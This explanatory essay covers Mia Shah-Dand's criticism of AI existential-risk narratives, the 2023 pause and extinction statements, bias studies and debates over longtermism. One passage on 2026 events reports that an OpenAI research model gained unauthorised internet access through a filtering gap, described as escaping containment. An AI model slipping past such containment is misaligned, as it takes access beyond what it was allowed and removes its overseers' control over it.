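# Mia Shah-Dand and the criticism of AI existential-risk narratives

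## The two 2023 statements and the objections to them

Mia Shah-Dand is the chief executive of Lighthouse3, a research and advisory firm in Oakland, California, according to the Carnegie Council's profile *Mia Shah-Dand*. In 2018 she published a list of 100 women working in AI ethics, which was the start of the organisation Women in AI Ethics. She argues that exaggerated talk about AI from well-funded, mostly male-led groups drowns out the people who study the harm AI does now.

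Her argument is part of a wider dispute over existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying most of humanity's potential. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are the usual examples. Some computer scientists and philosophers add advanced AI, because people might lose control of systems more capable than they are. Critics often link this worry to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live then. They also link it to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money and time. These links are real but loose, since someone who expects dangerous AI within twenty years can fear it for the sake of people now alive, without holding any view about the far future.

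By 2023, people who worried about AI had split roughly into two camps. "AI ethics" had come to mean research on systems already in use, such as whom a hiring program turns down, whom a face-recognition program misidentifies, and who labels the training data and for what pay. "AI safety" had come to mean research on keeping future and perhaps far more capable systems under human control, and much of its early money came from donors in effective altruism. The names describe the split poorly, since a wrongful arrest is also a safety problem and the survival of humanity is also an ethical question. They stuck, probably because the two groups had mostly trained in different fields and published in different places.

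### The pause letter

The dispute reached a wide audience with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter better known as the pause letter. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The institute dated the letter 22 March 2023, and newspapers began covering it a week later.

The institute called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. Other AI research could continue. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The rules were to be strict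 enough that any system built under them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

On 29 March Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The count later reached 31,810. Some of the early names were false. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relayed a report by Vice that the list had included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that someone had shared the embargoed text early and that pranksters had added names. The institute's staff had written the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else saw it only when asked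 to sign, and the institute conceded that not all of them agreed with every part.

The letter's best-known passage consists of four questions. The first two are whether people should let machines fill the news and the internet with propaganda and falsehood, and whether to automate every job, even the fulfilling ones. The other two are whether to build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace people, and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". Most criticism of the letter focused on replacement by nonhuman minds, which, unlike propaganda and unemployment, was not an ordinary policy subject in 2023.

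Further down is a list of demands on policymakers that people quote much less. The institute wanted:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarking and other ways to tell real media from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

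Almost none of the letter's proposals depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction. Auditors with real powers and rules that make developers pay for harm would also help someone refused a loan by a faulty program. The letter also states that decisions of this size should not rest with "unelected tech leaders", and its critics soon made a similar point.

### The reply from the researchers it cited

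The institute cited a dozen works to support the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. Several came from the AI safety field, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's paper on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Another was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who published under the joke name Shmitchell.

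It was an odd choice, because the four had argued that a large language model strings together likely sequences of words from its training text without any grasp of their meaning, which is nearly the opposite of crediting it with humanlike intelligence. Gebru and Mitchell had co-led Google's ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper (she says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned), and the company dismissed Mitchell two months later. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

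Mitchell answered first, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She objected that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and that the letter took questionable ideas as given and so set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and PC Gamer reported that it was the largest one listed for 2021, at about €3.5 million. That makes Mitchell's suspicion understandable, though a donor's interest does not show that the letter's reasoning is wrong. The institute had a fair answer to her point about vagueness: regulators could set the threshold by the amount of computation used in a training run, which most researchers accept as a rough measure of a system's power.

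On 31 March all four published a joint reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that the harms of "so-called AI" are real and present and follow from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems. In the passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and pointed out that they had proposed these themselves in 2021. But they objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds". They used "hype" to cover frightening exaggerations as well as hopeful ones.

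They also blamed longtermism for the error. *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, a news article from that week, reported that they called it a "dangerous ideology" and accused it of ignoring the damage that deployed systems do today. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) pointed instead to the exploitation of workers and the taking of data to enrich a few companies, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people. They wanted regulation to enforce transparency, including disclosure of training data, and to hold companies accountable for what they build and put on the market.

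The two sides disagree most about the pause itself. If the harm comes from companies deploying the systems they already have, pausing the training of bigger ones does not help the people being harmed. According to the institute's own FAQ, the pause would not have affected any product already on sale. The four authors were right on that point. Their case against the letter's policy list is weaker, because they had proposed parts of it first.

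The institute responded to both charges in an FAQ dated the same day as the joint reply. It answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether it was unconcerned about present harms, and named discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and the concentration of economic power. It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". On the charge of hype, it assumed that AI able to match the best humans at almost any task was possible and coming sooner than many had expected, but allowed that "we, and many others" might be wrong.

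### The letter from the global majority

The next objection was about whose warnings get heard. In early May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, left Google and began to warn of the dangers of digital intelligence. Reporters called him the "godfather of AI", and policymakers asked for his guidance. When a CNN interviewer asked him about earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru, he answered that her concerns were not as "existential" as his own.

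Sixteen women and non-binary people replied on 8 May with an open letter to news media and policymakers, which Coding Rights published in full as *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*. They wrote as members of the "global majority", a term for people of African, Asian, Latin American and indigenous descent, who make up most of humanity. The signatories included Gebru, Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, Nighat Dad of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation and Rosemary Ajayi of the Digital Africa Research Lab. Shah-Dand did not sign the letter.

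The signatories rejected the idea that "only wealthy white men get to decide what constitutes an existential threat". They argued that the risk is already existential for a refugee who loses the right to asylum because of racism in border management, or for a person whom a biased program cuts off from financial services. They complained that technology executives and their public relations departments had long defined how the press covers these dangers, while people who had lost jobs or gone into exile for raising the alarm remained marginalized. The timing helped their case. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023), the press release that accompanied the letter, noted that the White House had held a summit the week before with the heads of Google and Microsoft and the makers of ChatGPT.

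The disagreement is partly about the word "existential." In the standard definition, an existential risk threatens humanity as a whole, so the loss of one person's asylum claim, however terrible, does not qualify. The signatories used the word for a threat to the life or standing of particular people and communities. They could be right that Gebru's warnings deserved more attention than they got, even if Hinton is right that losing control of AI would be worse than anything she had warned of. Their requests do not depend on the definition. They asked journalists and officials to consult a wider range of experts and to seek guidance from the communities that technology hurts most.

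The sixteen criticized the habit of treating male technology executives as the natural authorities on risk. They did not mention longtermism or effective altruism, and they did not discuss the pause letter. A reader can accept their criticism without taking a position on whether AI could cause extinction.

### The extinction statement

Three weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which says in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 30 May.

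Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. Signatories from effective altruism include Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. But people who worked on the ethics of current products signed too, such as Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI. Another signatory, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, co-wrote a 2022 paper, cited in the pause letter, on how current AI might add to existential risk.

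The Center said it kept the statement to one sentence because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe AI risks, even though experts, journalists and the public were already discussing a broad range of risks. The short statement was meant to overcome that obstacle and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

Because the statement was only one sentence long, it left out how likely extinction is, how it might come about and what anyone should do to prevent it. A person who put the chance at one in a hundred could sign next to a person who put it at one in two. The company heads Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the pause letter, which would have halted their own work, but they could sign the new statement without committing to anything in particular. The list of signatories is therefore good evidence that many informed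 people thought the risk worth taking seriously, but poor evidence for any particular policy.

Critics responded to the second statement much as they had to the pause letter. An opinion piece in Scientific American contrasted "end-of-days hype" with what it called the real threat: wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care.

Some in the ethics camp saw no need to choose between present harms and future risks. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* covered another 2023 statement on AI harms, which Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed. When the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson shared the statement, she cited a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which held that both neglected present harms and uncertain future hazards "warrant urgent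 attention".

### What became of the pause

No leading laboratory paused in 2023, though OpenAI twice paused some of its own training in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models the company planned to release. The company cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped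 containment* (2026) traced that access to a gap in the filtering of internet addresses.

The pause letter had asked all the key developers to stop together, but in August 2026 OpenAI stopped alone. Days earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

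## What Shah-Dand argues about hype, expertise and harm

Shah-Dand gave her view of existential risk in *Changing the things we cannot accept*, a Women in AI Ethics blog post from 5 May 2023, a few days after Hinton left Google and three days before the sixteen published their open letter. The post has no byline, but its author says she has mostly funded the organisation herself since 2018.

### Her answer to Hinton

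Shah-Dand wrote about the coverage Hinton was getting and left aside whether people could lose control of digital minds. In her view, he had risked very little. He had told reporters that he still had good things to say about Google and that his praise would be more credible now that he had left. She contrasted him with Gebru and Mitchell, who lost their jobs there after warning about large language models. She also quoted Safiya Noble, who said she knew people who had given such warnings without collecting $44 million, the price Google had paid for Hinton's small company.

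Shah-Dand also wrote that technology billionaires lament the existential risks of their own products, yet none of them intends to stop investing in them. She thought they benefited from this because fear sells AI as it sells guns, making worry about imagined future risks "an effective marketing ploy" that earns free press coverage. She also thought that words such as "sentience" (the capacity to feel) and "singularity" (a point at which machine progress escapes human control) shift responsibility from the people who build a system to the system itself. Citing the writer Maria Farrell, she called all this part of a strategy to distract the media and sway the public.

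This is a form of the distraction claim, the claim that concern about existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Shah-Dand's version is stronger than most because she says the distraction is deliberate, but her evidence for that is thin. She infers that the executives' concern is "feigned" because they keep building. The same post contains another explanation, Hinton's remark that he consoles himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. She calls this a convenient rationalization, which may be fair, but a person can rationalize their work this way and still be sincerely afraid of its results.

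Another problem with the marketing explanation is that it fits a chief executive with a product to sell, but not Hinton, who had just given up his job, or Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014, when there was no chatbot to advertise. Shah-Dand's point about liability is more useful because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. If people talk about a program as though it had a will of its own, they are less likely to ask who released it and who should pay for the damage. But people who fear advanced AI can still want developers held responsible, as the institute behind the pause letter did when it asked governments to make them liable.

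In the post, she does not mention longtermism, effective altruism or the pause letter, although the letter had come out six weeks earlier. She also does not discuss any of them, or the extinction statement, in her founder's letter in Women in AI Ethics' *5 Year Impact Report* (2024) or in DeepDive's *AI Ethics*, an interview for the 2025 DeepFest conference in Saudi Arabia.

When the interviewer asked for three women everyone should listen to, Shah-Dand chose Gebru, Noble and Alex Hanna, the director of research at Gebru's institute DAIR, and told readers to order Hanna's forthcoming book *The AI Con*. She supported Gebru before the dispute over the two statements. Women in AI Ethics published the post "We Stand With Timnit" in December 2020, within days of Gebru's departure from Google. But recommending Gebru's work doesn't mean that Shah-Dand accepts her case against longtermism.

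### Money and the picture of an expert

Shah-Dand's explanation of what is wrong with AI starts with money. "Technologies reflect the values and priorities of those funding and building them," she told DeepDive. Women and minorities are scarce in the industry, especially in leadership, and she argues that this makes its products biased. She calls software unacceptable if it works well for one dominant group and badly for everyone else.

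The modest form of this argument is hard to dispute, because companies test for the failures they think of, and a team of similar people will tend to think of similar failures. It does not follow that a mixed team will produce a fair system. Much of a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so a diverse team that trains on the same skewed data will get much the same skew. The team might notice it sooner and have more reason to fix it, provided someone with authority listens.

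Shah-Dand then turns to who counts as an expert. The stereotype is a computer scientist or an engineer, and men dominate both professions. In her founder's letter, she separates two problems that people tend to conflate, the "pipeline gap", or shortage of women who study science and engineering, and the neglect of women who already do the work. By her figures, women are nearly half of the world's workforce but only a third of those working in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. She thinks the industry and the press dwell on the pipeline gap because it lets them overlook their own neglect of the women already in the field. The industry also ranks the humanities and social sciences, where there are more women, below computer science, so a lawyer or an anthropologist who studies what an algorithm does to people may not be seen as an AI expert.

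Recruiting more women will not fix this by itself. Shah-Dand cites the historian Mar Hicks's finding that when women come to dominate a field, others value it less and its pay falls. This is awkward for an organisation that encourages women to enter AI ethics, since success could lower the field's pay and make it easier to ignore. Her answer is to close the pay gap as well, and to change the standard of competence. She wants nurses and teachers to have a say before technologists bring AI into hospitals and schools.

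In this account, hype determines which experts the public hears. In April 2024, Women in AI Ethics introduced *The AI Ethics Revolution*, its history of the field, by complaining that a media frenzy created by "peddlers of AI hype" often overshadows women's contributions and sacrifices. In the DeepFest interview, Shah-Dand said instead that the surge in popularity of generative AI (programs that produce text, images and other media) had overshadowed the discussion of AI ethics.

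In 2023 she blamed frightening talk about the future, and in the interview she blamed enthusiasm for a product. Both can be true, and both count as hype in Gebru, Bender and their co-authors' sense of the word. The difference matters for the distraction claim because the two causes call for different remedies. ChatGPT's success would have pushed AI ethics down the news agenda even if nobody had mentioned extinction, so ending the warnings about extinction would not have brought it back up.

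Finally, Shah-Dand argues that harm to women goes unaddressed while attention is elsewhere. She told the interviewer that risks to women had grown with the spread of AI tools that make online gender-based violence easier, while funding for start-ups led by women remained "dismal". In March 2024 her organisation invited the congresswoman Yvette Clarke to discuss legislation on AI-generated harms to women and democracy, including deepfakes and disinformation.

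Her complaint about money extends well beyond people who fear extinction. In the 2023 post she wrote that white men also lead most "ethical AI" organisations, and that philanthropists keep giving to groups that already have plenty. An adviser had suggested that she hand her work to a better-funded body if she missed her fundraising target, which she thought would be a huge step backwards. A year later she turned the idea into an April Fools' joke, announcing in Women in AI Ethics' *I am giving up* that she would step down in favour of a "well-rested cis white man". The ideal candidate would find a comfortable middle ground on all ethical issues and have a record of hiring diverse leaders "in secondary positions", while experience of the problems themselves would only be nice to have. Her targets were technology companies and the non-profits around them, and she did not mention extinction.

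Shah-Dand asks donors to fund minority-led work in technology ethics, and she has an interest in this because she runs an organisation of that kind. That doesn't refute her argument any more than Musk's donations refuted the pause letter. Her organisation ran largely on her own money and on volunteers for four years before it received its first foundation money in 2022, from the Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network.

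### The list, the directory and the classes

Shah-Dand meant her 2018 list, "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics", as an answer to conference organisers and hiring managers who kept giving her the excuse that they did not know any qualified women. A committee now helps her choose 100 new names each year, partly because organisers kept asking for introductions to the same handful of famous women. The lists include lawyers, human-rights activists and anthropologists as well as technical researchers. In its 2024 report, the organisation acknowledges that lists suffer from self-selection and go out of date as soon as they come out.

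The directory followed in 2020. It is free to search, and by 2023 it listed more than 900 people, all of them women or non-binary. That is enough to refute the excuse that organisers can't find qualified women. But the figure doesn't show how many organisers used the directory, and a directory won't sway those who know of qualified women and still prefer a famous man. The report also says that a list can't solve the problem without effort from the people in charge.

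Other projects aim to change the public's idea of an expert. The "I Am the Future of AI" campaign began in 2022 and had gathered more than 40 career stories by June 2023. A mentoring programme, started during the pandemic with support from Lighthouse3, drew 130 participants from 23 countries. In 2023 Women in AI Ethics began free online classes with public libraries on algorithms, generative AI and tools for staying safe. It said in its announcement that it was offering them because hype is free while credible information about AI is behind paywalls. One participant said the class would help with people confused by "panic news". Shah-Dand also teaches AI literacy at Brooklyn Public Library, according to her DeepFest biography.

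This is a modest and sensible remedy for hype. It gives people with no technical training enough background to judge both sales pitches for chatbots and predictions of extinction, without requiring anyone to stop discussing extinction.

The organisation sorts the whole subject into six areas, which it uses to widen the discussion beyond technical questions:

- **Fairness and accountability:** models that are transparent and explainable, and that do not amplify their creators' biases
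- **Privacy and data:** ethical collection and sharing of data, and protection against misuse
- **Digital and physical safety:** safeguards against deepfakes, bots, autonomous weapons and "bio/neural AI"
- **Commercial and systems safety:** guardrails for commercial autonomous systems and artificial agents
- **Roles and rights:** limits on the disruption of lives and relationships as AI replaces people
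- **Society and sustainability:** access for marginalized groups, environmental impact and policy in the public interest

Two of the six areas have "safety" in their names. Research on whether an AI agent obeys an order to stop would fit under commercial and systems safety, and the area on roles and rights overlaps with the pause letter's question about automating every job. The framework therefore does not support the idea that Shah-Dand's organisation rejects safety as a subject, though it does not mention extinction or assess how bad the worst failures could be. In a January 2024 statement on the blog, the Women in AI Ethics board of advisors took a similarly broad view, objecting to treating AI ethics as a contest of good against evil, or as a technical problem for "experts" with elite credentials.

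### The image-generator test

In the summer of 2022, Shah-Dand ran a small test to show that machines reproduce the stereotype of the expert. She used DALL·E mini, a small, free image generator now called Craiyon, which is separate from OpenAI's DALL·E. She entered terms including "computer scientist", "data scientist" and "expert", and reported that all of them produced fuzzy images of white men. The program's website carried a warning that such models may reinforce or exacerbate social biases.

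A test like this can show that a bias exists, and anyone could repeat it. "Expert" is a well-chosen prompt because it names no particular occupation. If a model draws men for "computer scientist", a defender can reply that most computer scientists are men, but that reply doesn't work for "expert", since people can be expert in nursing or family law.

The test cannot show how large the bias is, because she gave no count of images and the faces are so blurry that their apparent sex and race depend partly on the viewer. She says such models amplify bias, but the test cannot distinguish amplifying a bias from reflecting it. That would take a large number of images and a known baseline. If 80 of every 100 captioned photographs of computer scientists in the training data show men, a model that draws men 80 times in 100 has copied the imbalance, while one that draws them 98 times has made it worse.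 Amplification is quite possible, because a model that favours the most typical picture will tend to drop the less typical ones.

The test also provides little evidence about her first premise, that bias comes from the people who fund and build a system. The model could have learned to produce pictures of men from the captions and photographs used in training, regardless of who built it. Results from one small model from 2022 also don't show how the image generators of 2026 behave. Two years later, in a collection of interviews, Women in AI Ethics (2024) repeated the general point, writing that models produce images of men for pairs of words such as "assertive" and "engineer", but it did not name a model.

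### Buolamwini's facial-analysis study

Her other example is much better supported. She told her DeepFest interviewer that Joy Buolamwini, then a researcher at MIT, had found that commercial facial recognition is less accurate for dark-skinned women. The study was *Gender Shades* (2018), which Buolamwini wrote with Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by skin type and sex, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products only had to tell whether each face was a man's or a woman's. None was wrong more than 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but the least accurate was wrong 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women.

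Every product was tested on the same faces, so differences in the photographs could not explain the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru also showed why a single accuracy score misleads: a product can do well on average while failing one group a third of the time, and nobody will notice until someone splits the results by group. This is the best support Shah-Dand has for her view that it matters who examines AI systems. She argues that women are at the forefront of AI ethics because many of those who examined these systems found that the systems were not designed for them.

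Her short summary leaves out two of the study's limits. The study tested how well software guesses a person's sex from a photograph, whereas police use the technology to recognize who the person is. Its error rates are also out of date. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018 and found that all three companies had improved. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21% to 1.5%, and IBM's from about 35% to 17%. Amazon, which the first study had not covered, had an error rate of about 31% for the same group.

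In 2019 the standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition programs. Many were more likely to mistake two different people for the same person if they were Black or Asian than if they were white, often by a factor of ten to a hundred. The gap varied a great deal between programs, and some of the most accurate had little or none. So the problem Shah-Dand describes extended to the technology police use, but it was avoidable. Three companies reduced it within months after two researchers published the numbers alongside the companies' names.

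## Longtermism and effective altruism in AI policy

When critics attack longtermism, they usually have in mind a calculation that Nick Bostrom, founder of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published in 2013 in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". He wanted a low estimate of how many people might live in the future, so he left out space travel and minds running on computers. He assumed only that a billion people would be living on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each.

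He then multiplied this number, 10^16, by a very small reduction in the risk of extinction. A millionth of one percentage point is 10^-8, or one in a hundred million, and 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8. Reducing the risk by that much would therefore save a hundred million lives "in expectation", meaning on average over all possible outcomes. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves one person from malaria, so saving as many lives with bed nets would cost $500 billion, if malaria threatened that many people.

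Bostrom's less cautious estimates, which include simulated minds, are far larger. An essay on longtermism from global dis:connect, a research centre in Munich, quotes his claim that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. At that scale, almost any attempt to prevent extinction, even one that will very probably fail, is worth more than almost any attempt to help people now.

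### Problems with the numbers

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the longtermists' ethics for the sake of argument but disputes their mathematics. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that humanity has to survive the risk of extinction in every century. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, it would need to keep that risk below about two in a million per century for ten million centuries. Toby Ord, a leading longtermist, puts the risk in this century at about one in six. The reduction that Bostrom calls tiny could therefore mean cutting the risk per century by a factor of roughly a hundred thousand and keeping it that low.

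Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, and people today lower it by 10^-8 in this century only. If humanity survives this century, it can expect about four more. At a billion lives per century, the benefit is 10^-8 times five centuries of life, or 50 lives instead of a hundred million.

Longtermists can recover a large value for reducing extinction risk today by assuming that the risk will fall to almost nothing after the next century or two and stay there. Ord believes something like this. But then the conclusion rests on a forecast about the next billion years, which is much harder to defend than the claim that extinction would be terrible. This reasoning also has the odd consequence that making this century safer is worth less the more dangerous someone expects later centuries to be.

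The correction can change practical advice. Thorstad reworked a 2017 estimate of what $250 billion spent on preventing biological catastrophes would achieve. One version had put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. The correction hardly changes that cost if the risk of extinction from all causes is 1% per century, but a 20% risk raises it to between $7,100 and $20,000. Good global-health charities save a year of life for about $100.

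A more common objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make it in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. They argue that expected-value calculations work best with frequencies from repeated trials, such as coin flips. Estimates of AI risk come from experts' opinions about something that has never happened. The estimates also change a lot. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, whose paper the pause letter cited, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

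Nobody can tell whether a policy lowers the risk by 10^-8, does nothing or raises it slightly, which is a very good reason to distrust any argument that depends on a change that small. This uncertainty is a weaker reason to ignore a risk that informed people put at several per cent. A risk can be above zero even when people decline to give it a probability, and governments prepare for nuclear war without past nuclear wars from which to estimate its likelihood.

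Loi and colleagues also accuse longtermists of treating very powerful AI as inevitable and asking only how to control it. This is a fair description of some company executives, but not of the Future of Life Institute, which would not have called for a moratorium if it thought AI development could not be stopped.

### People harmed today

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, argues on ethical grounds that longtermists let the number of possible future people outweigh the suffering of actual ones. Her main example is climate change. Ord and William MacAskill, who together founded effective altruism, both ask whether warming could end humanity, and MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive even fifteen degrees of warming. Crary finds it monstrous to rank a disaster lower because it would kill billions of people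 but not everyone.

Longtermists and their critics disagree partly over whether creating more happy people makes the world better. Many people think it does not, and that what matters is how well people live, not how many there are. On that view, most of Bostrom's 10^16 lives don't count toward the total, because people who never exist lose nothing. Longtermists such as Ord and MacAskill reject this view. Crary thinks the whole debate is confused, because it asks people to judge from no particular standpoint, adding up well-being across all of space and time.

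Her deeper complaint is that this way of counting hides injustice. If the police arrest a Black man because a face-recognition program misidentified him, an analyst who records the harm as two bad days in a cell will count it as small. It looks much worse to someone who knows how the police have treated his neighbourhood for fifty years. Loi and colleagues make the related point that many moral theories treat a basic right as a limit on what anyone may do to a person, one that even a large benefit elsewhere does not cancel.

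These are serious objections to strong longtermism, the view that the far future is the most important concern in nearly every major decision. A weaker version makes the far future one priority among several. Crary notes that MacAskill defends the weak version in his popular book and the strong one in academic work, and she says her criticism covers both. But it is much more effective against the strong version, because an official who holds the weak one can fund work on both AI safety and wrongful arrests. Concern for rights doesn't make extinction less important either, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would violate the rights of everyone alive.

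Crary has since applied the argument to the AI industry. In a talk in Delft, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) called longtermism the main tool AI companies use to present their work as philanthropy. She said that people who fear extinction often try to block regulation aimed at other harms. Her evidence is Hinton's remark that Gebru's concerns were less "existential" than his own. This shows how he ranks the dangers, but not that he has opposed any law. The pause letter's demands for liability and watermarking also count against her claim.

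She also doubts that language models can become agents, because she thinks an agent must be able to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. A system can be dangerous without meeting that definition. When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it did not first have to settle whether the model that had got onto the internet could reflect on its impulses.

### Money and access

Gebru's best-known criticism of effective altruism, published in Wired in November 2022, concerns money. It appeared weeks after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. According to the summary in We Count's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, she argued that the movement had shaped the AI research agenda and created a race to develop harmful systems. In a later conversation, Truthdig's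 *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said she was mainly interested in the links between that race and eugenics. Such historical links are weak evidence of what people in the field believe now, and the claim about money is easier to check.

It is also the criticism closest to Shah-Dand's own. In her 2023 post for Women in AI Ethics, she complained that "wealthy white men and their well-funded representatives are dictating our technological future". She was referring to technology companies and their celebrities, not effective altruists. She called the future risks "imagined" but did not discuss how anyone estimates them, and her recorded remarks do not address weighing future people against present ones.

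The Future of Life Institute shows that a few donors can fund a prominent advocacy group. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found it, and Crary reports that Musk gave it $14 million and that Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin gave it $650 million in 2021. PC Gamer's list, which had Musk as that year's largest donor, must have been incomplete. The institute used this money to ask AI companies to stop what they were doing, which is hard to reconcile with Crary's view that longtermism protects those companies.

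Gebru's claim about a race has better evidence. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. The founders of both companies said they wanted to make powerful AI safe, and both companies are now among the leaders in building it. Other investors would probably have funded large language models eventually, but people who feared the technology helped finance both companies.

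Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) spent $336 million on AI safety. They took the figure from a 2023 overview on the online forum LessWrong, so it excludes later spending. The sum is large for a research field that hardly existed in 2014, though small compared with what companies spend on building AI.

Some of the money has also paid for people to work in government. Open Philanthropy's technology policy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. A year later, Heinrich was one of the four senators running the forums at which the US Senate worked out its approach to AI. Loi and colleagues present this as proof of a direct channel of influence. The placement does prove access, but Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so the fellowship does not explain his interest in the subject.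 The four senators' report, published in May 2024, focused mainly on public spending on AI research, which someone trying to slow AI down is unlikely to have asked for.

The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is a stronger case for the critics. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It also mentioned bias and privacy, but the government had built the event around the most advanced systems. More than a hundred unions, charities and individual experts complained beforehand that the summit gave big technology companies too much room and left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. They were right about the guest list, but it is harder to say how much of that was due to effective altruists, because ministers were also hearing from Hinton and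 the heads of the AI companies.

Since then the movement's position has become more mixed. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. Five months later, however, the institute launched the Alignment Project, which uses money from governments, companies and philanthropists to fund research on keeping AI under control. The critics disagree about the movement's standing in Washington. Loi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that longtermism fitted well with the politics of the Trump administration. Crary said in April 2026 that Trump's second term had brought a shift from people who fear AI to "accelerationists", who want to build it quickly. Crary's account is more convincing, given that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had publicly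 accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025.

### The case without longtermism

The same kind of calculation works if it counts only people alive today. There are about eight billion of them, so a 1% chance of killing them all amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A policy that cut that chance by a tenth would save eight million lives in expectation. *The case for reducing existential risks*, published by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists, also argues, without relying on astronomical numbers, that people have a chance to solve civilisation's other problems as long as it survives.

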